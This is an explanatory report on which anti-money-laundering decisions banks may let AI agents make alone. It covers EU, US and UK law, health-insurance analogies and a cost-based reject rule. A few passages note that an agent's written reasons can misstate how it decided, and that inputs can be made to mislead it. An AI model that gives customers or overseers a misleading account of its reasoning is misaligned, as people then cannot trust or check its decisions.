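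Even if keeping a customer is a listed decision, closing an alert is probably something else. The only transactions named in point (b) of Article 76(5) are occasional ones, which leaves out payments by existing customers, most of what a bank handles. That omission would make little sense if "maintain" already covered every judgement about what an existing customer does. Article 77 separately requires banks to keep a record of each assessment of suspicion, including the circumstances they considered, whether or not a report followed. Legislators therefore had this decision in view and did not put it in Article 76(5). And if leaving a customer in place were enough to count as maintaining the relationship, a monitoring rule that ignores an $8,000 deposit would also be making a listed decision.

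The opposing argument is also reasonable. A bank usually asks whether to keep a customer because alerts have piled up, so an agent that closes every alert on an account can keep that question from ever being raised. A supervisor who cares about substance may give little weight to the fact that no single closure settled the question. No court has ruled on this because the provision does not apply yet.

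Point (b) probably doesn't cover closing first-level alerts, but it probably does cover a periodic review or second-level case that ends with a decision to keep the customer. Banks should also check what a closure triggers. If the bank's software lowers a customer's risk rating after several closed alerts, and a lower rating means fewer checks, the agent's closures have reduced due diligence without a person's involvement, which point (b) clearly forbids.

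### The data limit

Under point (a), the system may process only data that the bank obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which covers customer due diligence. That chapter includes ongoing monitoring, so the customer's file and account history should be safe to use. Investigators also rely on reports to the authorities, which fall under Chapter V, and on information that banks exchange about risky customers in formal partnerships, which falls under Chapter VI. On a strict reading, an agent that helps decide whether to keep a customer cannot use either.

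That would be a problem, because an earlier SAR is one of the best reasons to take a case away from an agent. Larkfield could probably keep its exclusion rule if ordinary software checked for earlier reports before the agent saw the case, because sending a case to an analyst is not a decision about the customer. A bank that gives the agent the whole case file faces more legal risk.

Banks in the partnerships may share AI-generated information only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight. An agent's unreviewed note calling a customer suspicious should therefore not go to other banks.

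### Explaining a decision without revealing a report

Point (c) lets the customer obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a SAR. This right also covers decisions outside point (b). If an agent helps a bank decide to hold an existing customer's payment, point (b) does not require a person to intervene, but the customer can still ask why.

In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that general data protection rules required the company to explain, in intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied. A complex formula was not enough. An agent's written reasons can misstate how it reached a decision, so a bank that simply forwards the agent's note could give a customer a fluent but wrong explanation.

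Article 73, however, forbids a bank to disclose that it has assessed a customer's activity for suspicion or may be doing so. If it closes an account because of such an assessment, it has to leave that out of its explanation. Recital 157 gives the customer an indirect remedy. She can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank processed her data lawfully, and she can go to court.

US regulators have recently tried to make such conversations easier. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that five agencies confirmed in a joint statement on 2 September that banks may share the facts behind a suspicious activity report (SAR), but not the report itself or anything that would reveal it. For example, a bank may tell a customer that it closed her account over suspected fraud. But the statement gives the customer no right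 to an explanation.

### What the EU list leaves out

Article 76(5) does not require a person to decide whether to file a SAR. Article 11 makes the bank's compliance officer responsible for reporting but does not specify who or what prepares and sends each report. A cautious bank would still have the officer's staff approve each one.

Under Article 71, a bank that knows or suspects that a transaction involves criminal proceeds must not carry it out until it has filed a report. It may then go ahead if the authorities have not objected within three working days. The bank need not wait if holding the payment is impossible or would hamper the pursuit of the people who benefit. Larkfield releases smaller payments when a fraud alert goes unanswered for 30 minutes, which an EU bank could not do once it suspected that the money was criminal.

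An agent makes it harder to say when a bank suspects something. Suppose it writes on Friday evening that a payment looks like laundered money, and no analyst reads the note until Monday. Under recital 138, banks should assess transactions using information they know or should know, which suggests that the unread note counts as such information. If so, a bank that lets an agent write conclusions at all hours needs people or automatic holds that can act on them at any time.

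### When a recommendation is the decision

EU banks have been subject to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018, and it will continue to apply alongside the new rules. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

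Ending a customer relationship or freezing someone's wages would normally meet Article 22's test of significance. Closing an alert would not, because nothing changes for the customer, who never learns of the alert. So Article 22, unlike Article 76(5), mostly restricts decisions that hurt people. It also protects only individuals, whereas Article 76(5)(b) refers to customers, who may be companies.

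In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it much less safe for banks to treat the word "solely" as an easy way out and have an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it withheld most of the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

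The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when it makes, performs or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the one company that knew how the score was produced.

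It is uncertain how far this reaches when the same bank runs the agent and employs the analyst. The gap is smaller there, since one institution holds the agent's logs, makes the decision and must answer for both. But a bank should not be able to escape Article 22 by having a clerk confirm what software recommends, and the Court defined "decision" broadly to prevent that kind of evasion. A bank would be unwise to rely on the difference, because a court could well treat the recommendation as the decision if analysts accept nearly every refusal the agent proposes and cannot show that they looked at the evidence.

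After July 2027, this argument will matter less for refusing or ending customer relationships, because Article 76(5) applies whenever an AI system is involved. It will still matter for decisions outside the list, especially holds on an existing customer's payments.

### The US bank that wanted to file from the alert alone

In February 2019 an unnamed bank sent the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) a plan for handling alerts about cash structuring, in which software would file the suspicious activity reports (SARs). In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the OCC agreed that its rules allowed this, within limits.

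The plan covered only US consumer accounts and alerts from a fixed set of structuring patterns. Software would fill in the form and write the narrative from the customer's details, the cash transactions, and the dates and branches. If a branch employee had raised the alert, the software would include the employee's text too. The bank would generally file within 30 days of the alert, and nobody would investigate first.

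The exclusion rules sent an alert to an investigator if it was about something other than structuring or if the customer had an earlier SAR. An earlier alert that the bank had closed without reporting did not count. The bank also excluded customers with other high-risk activity close to the cash deposits, such as wires to or from certain high-risk countries. Whitlock's alert would not have qualified anyway, because hers is a business account.

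The bank also promised to keep checking after it filed a report. If any alert appeared on the account within 90 days, a person would review the old and new transactions. If law enforcement requested the underlying data, staff would investigate manually and amend the report if necessary. Staff would also review a sample of the filed SARs by hand, correct deficient ones and use the findings to improve the process. The bank had proposed this sampling for a trial period, and the OCC responded that the bank's risk controls for the new process should include such testing.

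The OCC's reasoning depended on how much judgement a SAR requires. For structuring of $5,000 or more, a reason to suspect is enough to require a SAR. That standard implies some review, but the kind of review varies with the activity. According to the letter, a series of deposits just under the limit and close together can be an objective reason for suspicion, and software can recognise it from amounts and frequency. But when activity is merely unusual for a customer, the regulation requires a SAR only if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts".

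This distinction is the main obstacle to extending the letter to AI agents. The OCC approved automation because structuring involved little judgement, and banks buy agents to handle cases that involve more. Supporters of agents could argue that the regulation requires the facts to be examined but doesn't say a human must do it, and that in 2019 the only alternative to simple software was an employee. That is a fair reading of the text, but the OCC did not adopt it in the letter.

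The OCC also gave no opinion on whether these SARs would have the usual protection from lawsuits or whether the process met FinCEN's parallel rules, since both questions were for FinCEN to decide. It refused the bank's request for a "regulatory sandbox" in which mistakes would bring no penalties. It did not promise that every automated SAR would be adequate, and it warned that missed structuring or a backlog of alerts could break its rules. If the bank extended the process to other accounts or other types of SAR, it would need controls to match, and the OCC would monitor this through ordinary supervision.

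So the best-known US ruling on automation concerns filing and does not address closing alerts.

### The 2025 answers on SARs

The guidance has changed slightly since the letter. The OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2025) announced answers to common questions that FinCEN and four banking regulators issued jointly on 8 October 2025. The answers cover structuring, reviews of continuing activity, and the documentation of decisions not to file.

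The agencies' answer on structuring, that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, is consistent with Letter 1166, which also required a reason for suspicion. But it weakens the case for filing automatically when an alert is based on amounts alone. The agencies also stated that a bank need not carry out a separate review after a SAR to check whether the activity has continued. A bank that relies on the letter should still keep its 90-day follow-up, because the OCC based its conclusion on what the bank in that letter had promised to do.

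US banks need not record why they decided against filing a suspicious activity report, which makes it easier to let an agent close cases but harder to check its decisions. EU banks will have to keep their records of such assessments for five years after the customer relationship ends. A US bank that wants to test its agent later should keep the same records voluntarily.

### Where US supervision stands in late 2026

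For most of the past decade, US banks tested their monitoring software under guidance on model risk, the danger that a quantitative model is wrong or misused. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, replaced that guidance. It covers statistical models but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it applies to a scoring model that ranks alerts but not to an agent that closes them. It also withdraws a 2021 statement on how the earlier principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems. The new guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the regulators consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

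The agencies said in April that they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. It is unclear whether they have done so. Morrison Foerster's October newsletter on money laundering does not list one among the quarter's regulatory developments, but a request about models in general might fall outside its scope.

In November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Under the framework, controls could grow with the consequences of failure and with how much authority the bank hands over, whatever the technology. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Larkfield's drafters took a similar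 view when they set ceilings by harm.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has the practical ability to step in. If an AI agent closes alerts automatically and a person checks a sample each month, the process barely counts as on the loop, because the person reviews closures weeks after they happen. The framework sets no enforceable requirement, so an examiner would discuss this with the bank rather than treat it as a violation.

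By June, regulators were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

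The rule on anti-money-laundering programmes is not final either. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), published on 10 April, proposes changes to what those programmes must contain and replaces a July 2024 proposal. Comments closed on 9 June, according to the accounting firm BDO. It found no target date for a final version and expects banks to get about 12 months to comply. The Federal Reserve issued its own proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster still described all of them as proposals on 26 October.

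Under the Federal Reserve's version, enforcement would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, so a bank would rarely be penalized for one missed case. But an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads one pattern the same way across thousands of alerts, the failure is systemic almost by definition.

### The UK's named officer

UK law keeps a different decision for a person. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require a bank to appoint an individual as its nominated officer. When someone in the bank discloses a suspicion to the officer, the officer must consider it using the available information and decide whether there are grounds to know or suspect money laundering. This duty covers decisions not to report as well as decisions to report. Nominated officers who fail to pass on a suspicion can go to prison under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, so they have strong reasons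 not to let an agent decide for them.

The officer's duty starts only with an internal disclosure. An alert that an agent closes at first level never reaches the officer, and the regulations do not name a person who must close it. A UK bank therefore needs to write down whether an agent's escalation counts as a disclosure. If it does, an agent that escalates too many alerts will overload the officer with determinations that nobody else can make.

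The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may generally make significant decisions about people by automated means if it tells them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, so, as in the EU, a token human sign-off does not exempt it from these rules.

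In the table, "reserved" means that a person must take part in each decision of that kind. "Silent" means that no specific rule requires a person to take part, although the bank must still run a sound programme and is responsible for the result. The UK entries on automated decisions apply to customers who are individuals.

| Determination | EU, from 10 July 2027 | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a first-level alert | Permitted on conditions, mainly the data limit; "maintain" probably does not reach it | Silent | Silent |
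| Close a case without a SAR | Permitted on conditions, with a record; reserved if the case also settles whether the customer stays | Silent | Reserved for the nominated officer after a disclosure |
| File a SAR | Silent on who decides; the compliance officer is responsible | Permitted on conditions for consumer structuring, under Letter 1166; otherwise silent | Reserved for the nominated officer after a disclosure |
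| Hold an existing customer's payment | Permitted on conditions, with a right to explanation and challenge; GDPR Article 22 may also apply | Silent | Permitted on conditions if the effect is significant |
| Accept a new customer | Reserved | Silent | Permitted on conditions |
| Refuse or end a relationship | Reserved | Silent | Permitted on conditions |
| Carry out or refuse an occasional transaction | Reserved | Silent | Permitted on conditions if the effect is significant |
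| Raise or lower due diligence | Reserved | Silent | Silent, unless the effect is significant |
| Clear or confirm a sanctions match | Permitted on conditions; reserved if it settles an occasional transaction or a relationship | Silent | Silent, unless the effect is significant |

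## Should an agent be allowed to clear customers but not act against them?

Where the law leaves the choice open, a bank has to decide which outcomes its agent may reach alone. A common answer is asymmetric autonomy, which lets the agent decide one way alone but leaves the opposite decision to people. Usually the agent may clear customers but not act against them. Unit21's agents, for example, recommend either escalating an alert or closing it as a false positive, and a bank can opt in to automatic closing. Neither recommendation changes the customer's account.

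In FinTech Global's *What decisions can machines be allowed to make?* (2026), Tim Khamzin, chief executive of the vendor Vivox AI, similarly says machines can safely handle tasks such as triaging screening alerts but should not have final authority over exits, freezes, sanctions confirmations or policy exceptions.

The argument for this design is that acting against a customer does more serious harm than clearing one, that someone has to be accountable for that action, and that an agent can establish innocence more easily than guilt. Each claim is true for only some alerts.

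### How much harm each error does

If Larkfield's agent closed Dana Whitlock's business account in June, her card payments would stop, her suppliers would go unpaid in the middle of wedding season, and the next bank she applied to would ask why Larkfield had dropped her. Closing her alert instead would not affect her.

That comparison includes only the harm to Whitlock. Closing an alert by mistake can easily do more damage than wrongly closing an account. If her account were passing on the takings of an investment scam, closing the alert would let the scam go on, and the victims would lose their best chance of getting their money back.

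How easily a bank can undo an error also depends on more than whether the agent cleared the customer or acted against them. Closing an account is hard to reverse, but a mistaken one-hour hold on a payment is among the easiest errors to repair, and much easier than releasing money to someone on a sanctions list. Reversibility is therefore a reason to leave account closures and long freezes to people, but a weak reason to do the same for short holds.

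The claim is stronger when it comes to reasons and a hearing. A customer who loses an account can fairly ask why, and ask somebody to reconsider. A bank could meet that duty by having a person hear complaints afterwards, which UK law now accepts for many automated decisions. In financial crime, though, a later hearing often achieves little, because the bank is not allowed to tell Whitlock that it assessed her for suspicion, so she cannot rebut it. Somebody inside the bank has to consider her side before the decision takes effect, because nobody can argue it properly later. This is the best reason to keep a person involved in exits. It is weaker for fraud holds, where the bank can often phone the customer and ask whether she meant to send the money.

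### Who answers for the decision

Areg Nzsdejan, chief executive of the compliance software company Cardamon, told FinTech Global that machines cannot be prosecuted, fined or disqualified. He concludes that when a named individual is accountable for a decision, they should sign it off. FinTech Global's *AI can spot AML risk, but it can’t take the fall* summarises a similar argument from another vendor, Leo RegTech, which wants a qualified person to make the final call on risk classification and SARs.

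Both are right that a bank cannot pass the blame to software. But somebody also has to answer for missed cases, and some of the UK fines of 2025 were for monitoring that failed to detect suspicious behaviour. A bank therefore needs accountability whether an agent closes an alert or holds a payment, and the same standard should apply to both, whether that is a named owner for the row or a signature on every decision.

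In SymphonyAI's *Direct from ACAMS reality checks on AI in AML* (2026), a vendor's account of a conference panel, Brian Borawski of M&T Bank says people should stay in the loop wherever there is regulatory accountability or material impact on a customer. He lists SAR filings, complex sanctions decisions, account restrictions, exits and the onboarding of higher-risk customers. Onboarding is a decision in the customer's favour, so Borawski sorts decisions by their consequences rather than by whether they favour the customer. The EU's Article 76(5) does the same, since it covers accepting a customer as well as refusing one.

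### When one fact settles the matter

The third claim is strongest in sanctions screening. If the Ivan Petrov on the list was born in 1961 and the man Whitlock is paying was born in 1994, the match is false and the reviewer needs no more evidence. To confirm a match, the reviewer needs several facts that agree, because many men share a name, a nationality and even a birth year. A shared passport number would nearly settle it, but a bank rarely has the payee's.

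Castellum.AI's *Agentic AI*, a vendor's guide, describes a screening agent that can clear customers but not act against them. It checks details that the matching software ignored, such as date of birth, location and earlier matches. It can close obvious false matches or recommend an outcome to an analyst, and it escalates the rest.

The fact used to clear a match has to be reliable, though. A sanctioned man can give a false date of birth, and a list may carry an approximate date or several. Companies have no birth date, and US sanctions extend to companies at least half owned by listed people, even if the companies themselves aren't listed. A bank that lets an agent clear matches alone should specify which facts count and where they must come from. A birth date that another bank has checked against a passport is much more reliable than one the sender typed into a payment form.

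Transaction monitoring rarely offers such a fact. Nothing in Whitlock's file could prove by itself that her cash is clean. Her catering contracts, last June's deposits and a plausible invoice from the new payee would each make laundering less likely, but a launderer using a catering business as cover would have all of them. An exception would be a software error that explains the whole alert, such as counting a transfer between Whitlock's own accounts as new cash.

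Here the opposite of the third claim starts to be true. An agent can clear a monitoring alert only if it is satisfied that everything fits, but it can escalate one after finding a single thing that doesn't, such as a wire to a company that does not seem to exist. Proving guilt would take far more, but a bank never has to do that, because a reason to suspect is enough for a report.

An agent that clears most alerts will usually be right, so the risk of letting it clear them alone is easy to miss. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, a language model given only limited alert details escalated just 60 percent of the truly suspicious alerts. If it had been closing the rest alone, it would have dismissed four in ten real cases. Conventional rules and thresholds caught 78 percent in the same test but raised many more false alarms. The paper's full system, which retrieves further evidence before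 it judges, did much better overall, but the first model's result is still a reason for caution about agents that read only the alert.

### The argument for letting agents escalate and never close

Some people hold the opposite view, that an agent may escalate a case but should never close one. Their main reason is that nobody may look at an alert again once it is closed. If an agent escalates a harmless alert, an investigator can see the mistake and close the case, but if it closes an alert about a real crime, no colleague reviews the decision and the customer has no reason to complain.

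This also affects how a bank learns from the agent's mistakes. Larkfield will hear within hours about a payment it wrongly held, and it can fix the cause, but it may never hear about a missed case. After a year, the agent's record on adverse decisions will show many corrections, while its record on closures will look clean even if it closed cases it should have escalated.

A launderer who carries on after an alert is wrongly closed may trigger another, giving the bank a second chance to catch them. With human analysts, a different person may review the second alert. An agent is likely to judge it the same way as the first, and may even count the first closure as evidence for closing the second. Castellum.AI's agent uses match history, and the company suggests that buyers ask whether a system relies on its earlier judgements when the same person triggers a new alert. If it does, one wrong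 closure can make the next more likely. A bank can guard against this by letting an agent see earlier closures only if a person made or checked them.

The second reply is that people miss cases too. An analyst on the fortieth cash alert of the day is unlikely to give it a careful final check, and the agent should be compared with that analyst.

Escalation can also harm the customer. Whitlock's escalated alert opens a case, the case may lead to a SAR, and an investigator who starts from an agent's note calling her deposits suspicious may find it hard to judge them independently. A bank that escalates every doubtful alert exposes more honest customers to these risks and needs enough investigators to handle the cases.

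Some people who say AI should never make decisions have given it more power than they think. Kunal Bisariya of TD Bank Group, who sat on the same panel as Borawski, described AI in its present state as a filter that leads people to conclusions without making decisions. But a filter that selects which alerts get a second look is also closing the others, unless a person reads them.

### Whom each view protects

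People who would let agents clear customers but not act against them mainly want to protect the customer, while people who would let agents escalate cases but not close them mainly want to protect the public, including the victims of any crime that produced the money. The two groups could agree on how accurate an agent is and still disagree about which decisions it should make alone.

A customer's interests are easier for a bank to see, because she has a contract with it and can call to complain. The victims may live in another country and never learn which bank handled their money. A bank that adjusts its matrix in response to complaints will therefore tend to protect customers more and victims less, even if nobody intends it. A bank can protect both with an escalation-only design, in which the agent can neither close alerts nor act against customers, but this design takes the most staff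 time.

### Health insurance, where the asymmetry is law

US states have written the customer-protecting view into law for health insurers. These laws cover utilization review, in which an insurer or its contractor checks whether a treatment is medically necessary and may refuse to pay for it. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven new state laws that limit insurers' use of AI.

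Texas has one of the strictest rules. In 2025 its legislature barred reviewers from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". The definition includes systems that only suggest or recommend a decision, so on the plain wording a Texas insurer could not set refusals even to Recommend. The ban does not cover administrative support or fraud detection.

Other states let the software contribute. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows AI to take part in decision-making but not to issue an adverse determination until a person has completed a review involving a clinician. The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) allows AI to do the first review of a request but not to be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified reviewer must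 sign written reasons for a denial or downgrade, and a different one must hear the appeal. In Washington, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), insurers must also report the percentage of their denials that were aided by AI.

None of the Texas, Georgia and Iowa texts sets a similar limit on approvals. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began a trial with a comparable arrangement in six states in January 2026. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the companies that review requests must have clinicians confirm a refusal before issuing it, explain it in detail, and accept unlimited resubmissions. The guide calls for companies to combine technology and clinicians throughout, but it has no such confirmation step for approvals.

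These laws give banks some support for having people decide exits, refusals and long holds. Iowa treats delay as something close to denial, which is a useful model for holds. The laws give much less support for letting agents clear customers alone, because the financial incentives are reversed. An insurer saves money when it refuses treatment, and the companies in the Medicare trial can earn payments for requests they turn down, so the laws require a person where the institution profits from an error. A bank usually saves money when it closes an alert, since it avoids an investigation and keeps a customer. By the same reasoning, people should decide closures. The exception is a customer who costs more to monitor than she brings in, because the bank has a financial reason to drop her.

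A patient also knows when an insurer has refused a treatment, and has a doctor who can contest the decision. An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment bears most of the cost itself, whereas the harm from a bank wrongly closing an alert falls mostly on strangers.

### The suspicious activity report

A suspicious activity report (SAR) does not fit either view well. Filing one takes nothing from the customer at the time, but the report is secret, so she cannot contest it, and repeat SARs can lead the bank to end its relationship with her.

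Someone who wants to protect the public would see filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) as the safe choice, because it passes the case to investigators with more powers than the bank has, which is the purpose of escalation. The OCC's reasoning was compatible with this view when it let a bank's software file SARs on plain cash structuring. Someone who wants to protect the customer would answer that filing a report is an action against the customer without any of the usual safeguards, so a person should check it first.

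Practitioners mostly agree with the second position. Borawski keeps people involved in SAR filings. *AI, BSA/AML, & First Line Transactions* (Brewer, 2026), a slide deck for community bankers by a consultant at the compliance software company Abrigo, lists deciding on SARs among the things AI does not or should not do.

Having a person make the final decision on each suspicious activity report takes a small bank almost no time. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* puts filings at under one a week for a typical community bank and above 500 a day for the biggest institutions. If a final decision takes half an hour, 500 a day would occupy about 30 people full time. The case for letting software file alone therefore applies to a handful of very large banks, and even there it is strongest for reports that depend on amounts and dates.

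A bank that does let an agent file SARs should separate the decision to file from the decision to close an account. Suppose Larkfield's exit committee reviews any customer with three SARs. An agent that misreads Whitlock's wedding-season activity three times would send her case to the committee, and the reports would seem to confirm one another. The bank could count a report toward an exit only after a person has reviewed the activity behind it. Then an agent's mistake would still put her name in a government file, but she would not lose her account because of it.

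The decision not to file needs as much care as the decision to file. Anyone worried about missed cases has the same reason to want a person involved as at first level, and it is stronger here because an analyst has already found something that did not fit. Unusually, both concerns support having a person at this stage, so requiring one for both outcomes of a second-level case is easier to justify than requiring one for every first-level alert.

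### A rule that compares costs

A bank can also approach the question without picking a side in advance. Alex Mercer of the financial services firm Zeidler Group told FinTech Global that a firm could in principle automate any compliance decision if it accepted the consequences of a mistake. A simple rule expresses that idea in numbers.

The rule comes from work on character-recognition machines. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied when such a machine should decline to answer, and in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) he described the best balance between errors and refusals. In the rule's simplest modern form, set out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), every error carries the same penalty and every refusal carries a smaller fixed penalty. If the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer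 only when it is more than 90 percent sure. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) adapted the idea to decisions with two outcomes and unequal penalties, which require two separate thresholds.

For an alert, four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the case is truly suspicious.
- *c* is the cost of having a person review it.
- *M* is the cost of a missed case.
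- *W* is the cost of a wrongful act against the customer.

Assume for now that the reviewer always gets it right and that a correct decision costs nothing. If the agent closes the alert, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If it acts against the customer, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it hands the case over, the cost is *c*. The agent should take the cheapest option, which gives these limits:

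- Close alone if *p* is below *c* / *M*.
- Act alone if *p* is above 1 − *c* / *W*.
- Otherwise hand over.

If a review costs $25, a missed case $50,000 and a wrongful act $5,000 (all illustrative), the agent may close a case alone when *p*, the probability that the customer is guilty, is below 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. It may act alone when *p* is above 0.995, leaving less than a 1 in 200 chance that the customer is innocent. With these figures, the agent must be more certain to clear a customer than to act against one, because a missed case costs ten times as much as a wrongful act.

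The direction flips when *W* becomes larger than *M*. The other figures in this table are also illustrative, and a review costs $25 throughout.

| Case | *M* | *W* | Clear alone if *p* is below | Act alone if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $50,000 | $5,000 | 0.0005 | 0.995 |
| Small card fraud; the act is a frozen account | $2,000 | $5,000 | 0.0125 | 0.995 |
| Possible laundering; the act is closing a firm's only account | $50,000 | $200,000 | 0.0005 | 0.999875 |
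| Sanctions match; the act is holding a payment overnight | $1,000,000 | $500 | 0.000025 | 0.95 |
| Possibly fraudulent wire; the act is a one-hour hold | $30,000 | $100 | 0.00083 | 0.75 |

The agent should be freer to clear than to act in the cases of small card fraud and the firm's only account, as the customer-protecting view holds. It should be freer to act than to clear in the cases of the sanctions match and the one-hour hold. For example, an agent that is three-quarters sure a wire is fraudulent may as well stop it for an hour. A policy of letting agents clear but not act would therefore be wrong for some of these rows, as would the opposite policy.

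### Why agents would still seldom act alone

The table's limit for acting against a customer is much harder to reach than its limit for clearing one. Suppose 5 percent of the alerts in a queue are truly suspicious. To bring *p* from 5 percent to below 1 in 2,000, an agent needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely to turn up in a harmless case as in a suspicious one. To raise *p* from 5 percent to above 99.5 percent, it needs evidence nearly 3,800 times as likely in a suspicious case as in a harmless one. A reliable birth date could be strong enough evidence to clear a customer, but very little in an account history would be strong enough to justify acting against one.

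To the extent that innocence is easier to establish than guilt, it is because most alerts start out close to innocent. A bank therefore loses little by forbidding an agent to take serious action against customers, since the agent would rarely be sure enough to act anyway. Clearing customers still requires the agent to examine the alerts. At the community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts and filed nine SARs, roughly 1 alert in 780 led to a report. If the SARs are a fair count of the suspicious cases, an agent that closed every alert there unread would wrongly close more than the limit of 1 in 2,000.

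Cheaper review also reduces the agent's authority to close alerts alone, so an agent that helps analysts work faster weakens the case for replacing them, at least under this calculation. Crosman (2026) reports in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* that FNBO, an Omaha bank, says its agents halve the time it takes to research alerts. If that cut the cost of review from $25 to $12.50, the limit for closing alone would fall to 1 in 4,000.

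The opposite happens if review is very expensive. With the first set of figures, once a review costs more than about $4,500, handing over is not worthwhile at any value of *p*. Tortorella found the same effect with a classifier for diabetes. When the two kinds of error cost 50 and 25 units and a referral cost 12.5, referring a patient was never worthwhile. When the errors cost eight times as much, the system did best by referring every patient who scored between 0.10 and 0.90, which was more than half of them.

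The limits are slightly looser when the reviewer misses some real cases. If the reviewer misses one in five, handing cases over prevents only four-fifths of the loss, and the limit for the agent closing a case alone rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,600.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up losses without regard to who bears them. Mercer's condition is that the bank be willing to live with the consequences, but Whitlock and the victims bear most of them. A bank that estimated *W* from its own books might enter the few hundred dollars a year it earns from her, and the rule would then let its agent close her account on fairly weak evidence. It might similarly set *M* at the expected fine, which is zero if nobody finds out. An honest calculation has to use the customer's and the victim's losses, but neither of them has a say in the numbers the bank picks.

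An average also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. A man with the same name as a sanctioned person will repeatedly trigger false matches. If the agent wrongly holds 1 payment in 200, and most of those holds fall on the same few hundred people, the average cost looks acceptable even though the treatment of those people is not. The rule also leaves out the right to a reason and a hearing, and the legal requirement to involve a person in certain decisions. Those have to be separate limits that apply however low the expected cost is.

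The rule treats each alert as independent of the others. But an agent repeats its mistakes, and 1,000 missed cases with a single cause can be much worse than 1,000 unrelated ones, because criminals look for gaps they can reuse.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a system to decline to answer. In an ambiguous case, the evidence fits both outcomes, so *p* falls somewhere in the middle and the cost rule handles it well. A novel case, such as a laundering method that appeared last month, is unlike anything the system has learned from. Novel cases can include material made to mislead the system. The system may be confident and wrong about a novel case, in which case *p* is very low and the rule lets it close the case.

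Their survey describes a remedy, a separate filter that decides whether a case should reach the system at all. A rule that sends new payees or new types of account straight to an analyst is one such filter. The filter doesn't account for where the system tends to make mistakes, so a bank needs both the filter and the cost rule.

The largest gap is in knowing *p*. Chow's result assumes that the system knows the true probabilities, which Tortorella notes are extremely hard to obtain in real cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes setting a separate threshold for each class of case. A language model can write "99.95 percent confident" at the end of a case note, but the figure is accurate only if no more than 1 in 2,000 of the alerts it marked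 that way turn out to be suspicious. A bank would have to check thousands of those closures by hand to find out.

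## Which alerts may an agent close alone, and on what proof?

A bank can pick a type of alert that is nearly always harmless, work out why, and let the agent close an alert only after confirming that the reason applies. People then check enough closures to find out how often the agent gets one wrong. This way, the bank does not have to trust the confidence figure that the agent writes at the end of a case note.

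Vendors reserve automatic closing for low-risk alerts but rarely define the term. Perelman defines them as alerts that "the agent and your historical data agree are clear false positives". This describes how earlier alerts ended but not why they were harmless. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, sets a more useful standard in its 2023 guidance, *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting*. Before closing an alert, a bank must be satisfied that it can explain whatever was abnormal. An alert type is therefore low-risk if one explanation accounts for nearly all of its alerts and the bank can confirm that explanation from records the customer did not write.

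### What makes an alert type low-risk

A type of alert that an agent may close alone has to be defined narrowly, by one monitoring rule, one kind of customer and one expected explanation. "Cash alerts" is too broad because it covers caterers, currency dealers and drug couriers, as is "alerts on low-risk customers", which covers every rule the bank runs.

The bank also needs several years of its own decisions on that alert type, including some that ended in a SAR. An alert type with 20,000 closures and no SARs may be harmless, or analysts may never have investigated it closely. Either way, the bank can't use those closures to test whether the agent recognises a bad case.

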